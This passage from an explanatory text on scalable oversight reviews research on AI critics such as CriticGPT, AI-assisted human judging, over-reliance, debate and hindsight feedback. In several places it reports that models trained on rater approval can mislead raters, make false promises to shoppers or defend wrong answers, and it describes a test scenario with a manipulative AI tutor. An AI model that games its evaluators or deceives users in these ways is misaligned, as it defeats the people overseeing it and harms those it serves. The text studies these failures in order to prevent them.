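McAleese and colleagues mainly aimed to train a critic with RLHF. CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, reviewed code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. It quoted parts of an answer and attached a comment to each. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT objected that someone could get round this with a similarly named folder. For example, /safedir2/secret.txt would pass the check.

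Training began with contractors editing ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered program three times and were asked to make sure it missed the bug at least once. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The researchers replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project.

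The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on their own explanation. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained an invented problem or a *nitpick* (a trivial complaint), how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Training then followed the InstructGPT procedure, with critiques in place of answers. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trained the critic to earn high scores from it.

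Planted bugs matter because raters of critiques, like raters of code, can fail to recognise errors. A rater who doesn't know a programming library can't tell whether a critic's complaint about one of its obscure features is right, and a rater who has missed a bug can't penalise a critique for missing it too. The reward model would then learn to favour critiques that sound expert, and training could produce a critic that misleads people about flaws instead of revealing them. But the contractor who planted a bug knows it is there, so they can judge whether a critique caught that bug without relying on their own skill at finding errors.

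McAleese and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that training critics on code with planted bugs helped. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they reviewed ordinary poor answers, but agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and they had a description of it. Critics trained without any altered code did so badly in automated tests, on both planted and natural bugs, that the researchers did not pay for human evaluations of them.

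Knowing about one bug doesn't tell a rater whether the rest of the program is correct, so the critic can still gain reward by inventing a second problem that the rater can't rule out. Planted bugs were also more serious on average and harder for people to find than the mistakes that models make by themselves. A critic trained only with reinforcement learning on these data learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

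### Completeness and false alarms

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to raise false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search that runs after training. The search forces the critic to start by quoting part of the answer, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic add another quotation to each of these two and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest value of

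reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

The bonus determines how much completeness counts. Suppose that one critique has a score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and quotes five. A bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage puts the first critique ahead, 2.2 to 1.9, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the second ahead, 2.9 to 2.6. Developers can therefore make the critic more cautious or more thorough without retraining it. The version used in most of the experiments quoted about four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for people rating outputs in RLHF, because testing each one would require a new set of ratings.

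### How well CriticGPT did

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Raters then compared the critiques without knowing the source of each one.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural errors (mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had caught). They preferred its critiques over 80% of the time on planted bugs, and CriticGPT caught many more of those bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in people's knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely do better than the model.

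CriticGPT also beat ChatGPT as a critic, again by 63% to 37% on natural errors. Training contributed a good deal to this advantage. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a larger ChatGPT without the critic's RLHF training would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch planted bugs at the same rate.

Someone had already spotted each of the natural errors, and they were typically easier for people to find than the planted ones. This test therefore doesn't show how often a critic would catch the natural mistakes that raters overlook.

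In another condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Raters preferred these teams' reviews to those of unaided people 60% of the time. The teams' reviews were more complete than those of people working alone but included more nitpicks and invented problems, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews.

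The teams' critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, and they were preferred to unaided people's critiques 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT's. So the people in the teams contributed mainly by removing false claims. That is still valuable, because CriticGPT could achieve a similarly low rate of false claims only by becoming less thorough.

### Answers once rated flawless

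McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the critic had little training for them. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers they reviewed.

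This is the paper's most direct evidence that critics could improve real training data, because a rater had missed the errors in the ordinary process. It also suggests that asking a second person to check is much less effective than asking one person to check with a critique. But the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and the paper describes no such selection for the 6%. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critic's selection of which answers to recheck, which would also be useful.

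The experiment also had no planted flaws that could show who was right. A reviewer who reads a confident but mistaken critique may lower the rating of a good answer. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the model invented.

### Where CriticGPT fell short

When McAleese and colleagues measured people's accuracy directly, the critic did not significantly improve it. They used difficult competition-style programming problems whose solutions could be checked with a test suite. Contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code.

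The researchers suspect that the critic was outmatched, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search. A strongly optimised policy would have a similar advantage, since training samples a huge number of outputs and reinforces those that get past the critic. The amount of computation a critic receives may matter as much as how well it is trained.

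McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short, single-file programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines, where a critic has no single passage to quote. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but its rate was still quite high. The researchers also warn that critics could remove some human biases while adding new ones. If every rater reads comments from the same critic, the raters will share its mistakes, and collecting more labels won't average them out.

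McAleese and colleagues assumed that a policy trained on assisted ratings would write better code. They did not test this because training policies with and without the critic was too expensive. They describe critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and they did not train a second critic to help people judge the first.

### From research critic to code reviewer

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to integrate similar models into its labelling of RLHF data. It has since disclosed more about a different use: reviewing code for the programmers who will rely on it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their newer reviewer, trained as part of OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models,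 can search a whole code base and run programs. Giving GPT-5 those two abilities helped it catch more critical errors and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for reviews improved it further. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz explains the motive by saying that developers enter an "oh no zone" once AI systems write code faster than people can verify it.

Programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so the designers accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

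P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the comment has probability p of being correct, it saves an average of 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes, which is positive when p is above about 21%. A comment about a spelling mistake that would save only 4 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

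OpenAI's reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's own code, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. OpenAI's programmers change the code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that they find many of the comments useful, but it doesn't show whether the other comments were wrong, whether all the changes were improvements, or how many bugs the reviewer missed.

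OpenAI uses separate automated checks to train models to write code. Unlike the reviewer, these checks can be oversensitive, because catching errors matters more in training than avoiding false alarms. They can also use information about the task that a reviewer wouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one model for both training and review, because a policy that optimises too hard against it could learn an overcautious or stylised way of writing code that makes the reviews worse. The automated checks score the policy's code directly, whereas CriticGPT was meant to help a person score it. Trębacz and colleagues do not report whether OpenAI's raters now use critics when they compare answers.

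The code writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues monitor this by comparing how often programmers change code after the reviewer comments on it. Programmers do so after 46% of comments on proposals written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on proposals written by people, which the researchers regard as similar effectiveness. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones using far less computation than writing the code had taken. But when the researchers reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on the model's code than on people's code.

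They also call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. A reviewer designed to withhold uncertain comments makes that mistake easier, since a programmer who sees no comments can't tell whether the reviewer found no problems or withheld possible ones.

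## Do people judge better with a model's help?

Critiques and other kinds of help are worth giving to supervisors only if they help them judge better. To test this, researchers use questions whose answers they know but the participants don't, and compare the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, and people with the model's help. If people get 60% right alone and 75% with help from a model that gets 80% right, the help has improved their judgments, but developers would get better labels from the model alone. Similarly, raters liked reviews by people working with CriticGPT no better than CriticGPT's own.

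Researchers call it *complementarity* when people and a model together do better than either alone. This can happen when people and the model make different mistakes. But a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which *READY or Not* (2026) cites, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the results at the end.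 Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it.

Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a test of many school, university and professional subjects. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot trained with RLHF.

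| | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did far better than either the model alone or people alone, which they could not have done by copying the model's direct answers. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, which exposed inconsistencies in the model's answers. Those answering questions about a story asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

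The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues also dropped the best participant from each group, because these two scored 84% and 89% unaided, more than the model. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but dropping these two also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The others saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Supervisors of a more capable model would have no answer key, although the participants' accuracy hardly improved as they went along.

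The model's help raised people's confidence as well as their accuracy. On MMLU, people working alone gave their answers an average 54% chance of being right, and were right 57% of the time. With the model, they were 80% confident on average and right 75% of the time. Even when the weighted vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### How a better average can hide copying

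*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's help when it is wrong. Average accuracy can conceal it. Suppose that the model is right on a share p of the questions, and that people with its help are right on a share a of those questions and a share b of the rest. Then

accuracy with help = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Someone who copies every answer has a = 1 and b = 0, and so scores p, exactly like the model. If the model is better than the person, copying raises the person's score while removing any chance that they will catch its mistakes. The table shows this with invented numbers for 100 questions:

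| Invented example | Right answers where the model is right (80 questions) | Right answers where the model is wrong (20 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| People who mostly copy | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| People who check the help | 68 | 14 | 82 |

Copying raises the total by 17 and checking by 20, so the averages look similar. But people who mostly copy catch only 3 of the model's 20 mistakes, though they would have caught 12 alone. People who check beat the model because they correct 14 of its mistakes and reject only 12 of its right answers.

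The helper model's mistakes matter disproportionately in RLHF. Raters who copy the helper will approve any output whose flaw it misses, and training will then make such outputs more common.

### Evidence, reasoning or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a kind of help that avoids this. Google DeepMind asked participants to judge whether sentences written by its chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences already had reliable labels from trained fact-checkers. The helper was a version of Gemini that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

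The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the majority vote for these sentences and the checker's verdict for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is only about 1.6 points because the majority vote's 10.8-point advantage applied to just 15% of the sentences (0.15 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6). The gain may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

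They then tested whether the checker could help people with the very sentences on which it was less accurate than they were. One group had no help, and nine other groups each saw a different selection from its output. The table shows how individual raters did with some of these:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
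| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Seeing the checker's reasoning and verdicts made people about 15 points more accurate when the checker was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Average accuracy rose slightly because the checker was right more often than not. Also showing people the checker's confidence did not prevent the harm, even though that confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Showing only an overall verdict caused no significant over-reliance, but it didn't significantly raise overall accuracy either.

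Showing people selected quotations was the only help that improved their accuracy when the checker was right without reducing it when the checker was wrong. The checker can draw the wrong conclusion from a good source, but a reader who sees only the source can still draw the right one. A program also confirmed that each quotation matched the text in the search results, and nobody could check the reasoning this way.

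People over-relied on the checker despite a warning in the instructions that it made mistakes and a reminder on the display that its output could be misleading. When Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay for scoring at least 80%, unaided people did better on the sentences that the checker got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts over-relied on it as before.

In the condition with opposing cases, people saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They didn't over-rely on the checker, but the arguments also didn't help them when it was right, so they may have ignored both. This is a weak test of debate between models, because people had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help and the checker wasn't trained to argue both sides.

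The evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause over-reliance is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence that quotations raise accuracy is weaker (p = 0.023). If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low by chance almost a fifth of the time.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people with more experience of fact-checking scored 74.1% without help on the same low-confidence sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the model's full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

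Practice also complicates the study's best result. When people who had quotations judged the low-confidence sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided people. But the unaided votes came from the first round, while the round with quotations was open to people who had already taken part. When Jain and colleagues later compared only practised raters, the figures were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Sending the checker's uncertain cases to people was still more accurate than using the checker alone, but showing those people quotations added almost nothing.

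### Two suggested answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering reading, science, logic, fact-finding and the detection of deceptive AI assistants, and put them to GPT-5-mini and 420 people recruited online. The model scored 68.9% and the people's majority answer scored 49.9%, excluding one source on which the model was almost perfect.

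Choosing between the person's answer and the model's by their confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect choices could not have raised accuracy more than 8.9 points above the model's own. The model's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it did not predict whether the model was right.

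Xu and colleagues then selected questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions they kept for testing, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain looks different when divided according to whether the model's own answer was right:

| | People alone | With two suggestions | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval for the gain |
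|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 | 5.8 to 29.0 |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 | −2.2 to 12.7 |

About two-thirds of the overall gain came from the 46 questions that the model answered correctly. On the other 76, the improvement was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that people over-relied on the suggestions. When the model was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. Those answers were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for answers from people who rejected the suggestions.

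This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than Jain and colleagues found, because accuracy didn't fall when the model was wrong. The 61% also includes people who would have picked the same wrong answer without help. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the two gains differed. A rough calculation from the intervals gives a difference of 12 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 26. So copying is a likely explanation, but the suggestions might have helped about equally in both cases.

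The majority votes also point towards copying. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% among unaided people, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% among people who saw the two suggestions. A vote corrects mistakes only when people make different ones, so the suggestions may have led people to the same wrong answers. Voting helped much more among the people who saw quotations in Jain and colleagues' study, raising accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%. However, those people had an easier task and cast more votes per item, and neither study was designed to test whether help makes people's mistakes more alike.

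Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving readers of a long story something specific to look for. They did harm on tedious questions, such as evaluating deeply nested logical expressions, where people could have found the answer by working carefully but could use a suggestion as a shortcut. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

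Limiting people's options can work better than giving them suggestions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which an AI system restricted people to a calibrated subset of the possible actions, and together they did better than either people or the system alone. These participants didn't have to decide when to defer to the system, whereas Xu and colleagues left all the options open and let participants decide how far to trust the suggestions.

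### Splitting the question into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the results. This resembles recursive reward modelling, in which helpers each handle part of an evaluation. On the 122 test questions, majority accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 35.2% for unaided people.

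The method did well on long stories and on questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which was the only thing people had to judge. Leike and colleagues had warned about such omissions, saying that helpers must together cover everything that matters.

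Xu and colleagues found that in conversations with a hidden agenda, people caught attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering the user towards finding a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. A system that sent each kind of threat to the better judge might do well, but it would need a signal other than the model's confidence to decide where to send each case.

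### What to show raters

These results favour showing raters evidence they can check and letting them draw the conclusion. For a factual claim, the evidence could be a quotation from a source. For code, it could be an input on which the program fails, though neither of the recent studies tested this. A critique usually combines evidence with a verdict, so raters could still over-rely on one that points to a real passage if it also includes a verdict that the answer is wrong.

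Developers could also ask raters to commit to a judgment before they see any help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but did not test it themselves. Committing first takes more time, and raters lose some of the benefit of a helper that directs their attention. That benefit seems to be why suggestions helped with long stories.

Whatever kind of help they choose, developers need to measure how well raters judge when that help is wrong. They can include some outputs whose quality they already know and on which the assisting model makes a mistake, then compare raters who see its help with raters who don't. They would have to repeat the test as the raters gain experience, because help that is useful to beginners can mislead the same people a few months later. If the assisting model is already more accurate than assisted raters on some kind of output,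 that is a reason to give the raters other kinds of output rather than have them approve the model's answers.

### Experts, long tasks and persuasive helpers

Neither recent study gave a model's help to expert raters. Experts might be better at rejecting wrong suggestions, but they might also have less to gain, as the practised fact-checkers did. Xu and colleagues expect that the results could be very different with experts, particularly on the advanced science questions.

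The tasks were also short. Jain and colleagues asked about single sentences, and Xu and colleagues encouraged people to spend no more than ten minutes on a question. Supervising an AI agent can mean reviewing hours of work that the supervisor didn't watch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this problem by giving 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. People readily noticed when the agent introduced a defect that made a check fail, but when a defect passed the study's hidden checks and nothing visibly failed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some performed only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Showing raters evidence may therefore not be enough if they have to interpret it themselves.

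The helpers in Jain and colleagues' and Xu and colleagues' studies were not trained to change participants' minds. A helper trained on raters' approval would be rewarded for being convincing, and might learn to defend wrong answers as the policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. Quotations might then be less safe than they were here, because a helper can mislead people with genuine quotations by leaving out contradictory ones. One possible defence is to add another helper. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a model that watches a conversation between a person and a persuasive AI system and privately advises the person. It cannot block the other system's messages, so the person still has to decide which model to believe.

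## Does better-informed feedback train better models?

Most studies of assisted judgment measure whether people reach the right verdict more often when given a quotation or a critique, but don't test whether training on those verdicts would produce a better policy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, states the usual inference that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one. In a direct test, two groups of raters would judge the same outputs, only one of them with a critic's help. Developers would then train a policy on each set of ratings and have independent experts grade both policies. McAleese and colleagues found nearly the same comparison too expensive to run for CriticGPT.

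The inference can fail because training changes which outputs the judge sees. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer, rejects 95% of wrong ones and always accepts the other 5%. Strong optimisation removes the rejected answers and leaves the accepted ones in their original proportions. If the policy starts out right half the time on an easy prompt, it ends up right 95% of the time. If it starts out right 1% of the time on a hard prompt, it ends up right only 17% of the time, because the accepted wrong answers outnumber the correct ones by five to one. A helper that halved the judge's errors would raise that to 29%. In all these cases, the judge was at least 95% accurate on the original policy's answers.

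Four recent papers come closer to the missing test. All four used feedback from language models instead of people, though one had people try out the trained models.

### Debate as a source of rewards

In a *debate*, two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, who decides which is right. If each model is rewarded for convincing the judge, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate produces more accurate reward labels. In earlier experiments, debate had helped more when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge than when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues studied the second case, where a debater can't help simply by passing on hidden evidence.

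The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program could check. The judge was always a weaker language model than the debaters. In this version of debate, a *proposer* writes a solution and a *critic*, the same model in another role, agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of argument, the judge rules the solution correct or incorrect. The main comparison was with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser writes a solution and argues for it unopposed. In a third condition, the judge saw only the solution.

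Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The last column of the table shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

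| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

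Debate helped on three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong solutions the more important error to reduce, because it teaches the policy to repeat them, while rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

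They conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two failures, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's statement instead of checking it. Since both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't separate their effects or rule out that debate simply works better with more capable models.

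Checking was easier than solving, as much of the case for RLHF assumes, but that wasn't enough for debate to succeed. The debating models solved 60–74% of the problems and judged 76–91% of solutions correctly, and the gap was also large in the pairings where debate failed. Part of the gap is to be expected, because a verdict has only two possible values and a guess is often right.

McAleese and colleagues had suggested that a single critique might be much weaker than a longer exchange such as a debate. In this experiment, the longer exchange added nothing. Where debate helped, judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, judges given a second independent adviser still did worse than judges given a debate, so the benefit of debate there doesn't seem to come just from giving judges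 more to read.

The size of the benefit depends on details such as the judge's prompt, since a simpler one cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train a policy on any of these labels. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could grade the judge, but developers can check answers to such tasks automatically and don't need a judge. The researchers hope debate will also help with work such as designing experiments, but they didn't test this.

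### A weaker model's comments

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, did train the stronger model. Their weaker model comments on the stronger model's attempt instead of supplying answers or verdicts. It might point out that a condition is missing, and the stronger model then revises.

In a first test without any training, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, revised its answers in response to feedback from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

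Some of the gain on IFEval may come from getting a second attempt, because Jin and colleagues had no condition in which Phi-4 revised without a comment. They did test harmful comments, choosing where possible one that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

| | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone | 77.8% | 83.8% |
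| With a fresh comment on each attempt | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| With a harmful comment, reused for every attempt | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On IFEval, most of the gain remained even when the comments were harmful, which suggests that revising helped whatever the comments said. On GPQA, harmful comments removed the whole gain, so the quality of the comments mattered.

For training, the strong model writes eight answers to each prompt, the weak model comments on each, and the strong model revises them. A filter keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a second check for relevance and usefulness. The strong model is then trained to answer as if it had already received the comment. With the comment in view, it gives a probability to every possible next token at each point in its original answer. It then learns to give similar probabilities without the comment, by minimising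 the KL divergence between the two sets.

After this training, Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a second experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model commented on the work of a 4-billion-parameter one. On 121 science questions kept out of training, the larger model's average score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The peak overstates the method's benefit because it was chosen using the same questions.

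The filter also requires an answer key to identify correct revisions, and developers who have one could reward correct answers directly. Jin and colleagues did not train a comparison model this way, so some or all of the improvement may be due to the answer key rather than the comments. Weak critics would be most valuable on tasks without an answer key, where this filter would not work in its present form.

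### Feedback after the consequences

The value of advice often depends on what happens when someone follows it, which an evaluator can't see at the end of a conversation. So Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected feedback after showing the evaluator a simulated outcome. They used a shopping assistant much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. The customer asks about a feature they need, then buys one of three products or none.

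Ordinary feedback at the end of the conversation depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can influence that. In simplified form,

immediate feedback = E[u], with outcomes drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight feedback = E[u], with outcomes drawn from a simulation

where u is the outcome's value to the customer. An assistant can increase the first by making false promises. To increase the second, it has to lead the customer to a better choice. The simulation can be wrong about the world without creating a reason to deceive, provided that its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

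During training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between pairs of conversations. Liang and colleagues trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter assistant on choices made before the outcome and another on choices made after it. They then recruited 200 people online to shop with one assistant or the other and rate the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase had the feature they needed. The researchers scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

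| Average result with human shoppers | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

This is the clearest evidence among the four papers that better-informed feedback can train a better policy, because the assistants were trained on feedback that differed in what the evaluator knew, and people then tested them. Shoppers initially liked the two assistants about equally, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have missed the difference. Hindsight training also seemed to help outside shopping. On tests for invented information, average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate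 feedback and 50% after training on hindsight feedback.

The human test covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies prepared in advance. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a table records whether a television has the required resolution. No such table exists for advice about a career or an economic policy, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Their theory allows the assistant's own model to produce the simulation. The assistant would then have no incentive to lie about the outcome, but it could still learn to sincerely give bad advice wherever the simulation repeated the assistant's misconceptions.

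In the human test, people who bought nothing received no further information. Real customers also rarely find out how good a product they rejected would have been. Feedback based only on what customers later discover would therefore often fail to penalise an assistant that wrongly talks people out of a purchase.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* is a way of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. It comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules create incentives. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that supplied the second answer, the *source*, is scored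 on how much it helped the expert to predict the first one, the *target*:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 10% to 40%, the source scores ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source scores −0.69. The models take turns in each role, and their scores add up. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is correct. An honest and informative answer should help predict what other models say, including their likely mistakes, more than a deceptive or vague one would.

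Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, meaning that no model can expect to score higher by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. They also prove an approximate version for models with different prior beliefs, which requires a large and representative pool of models and experts.

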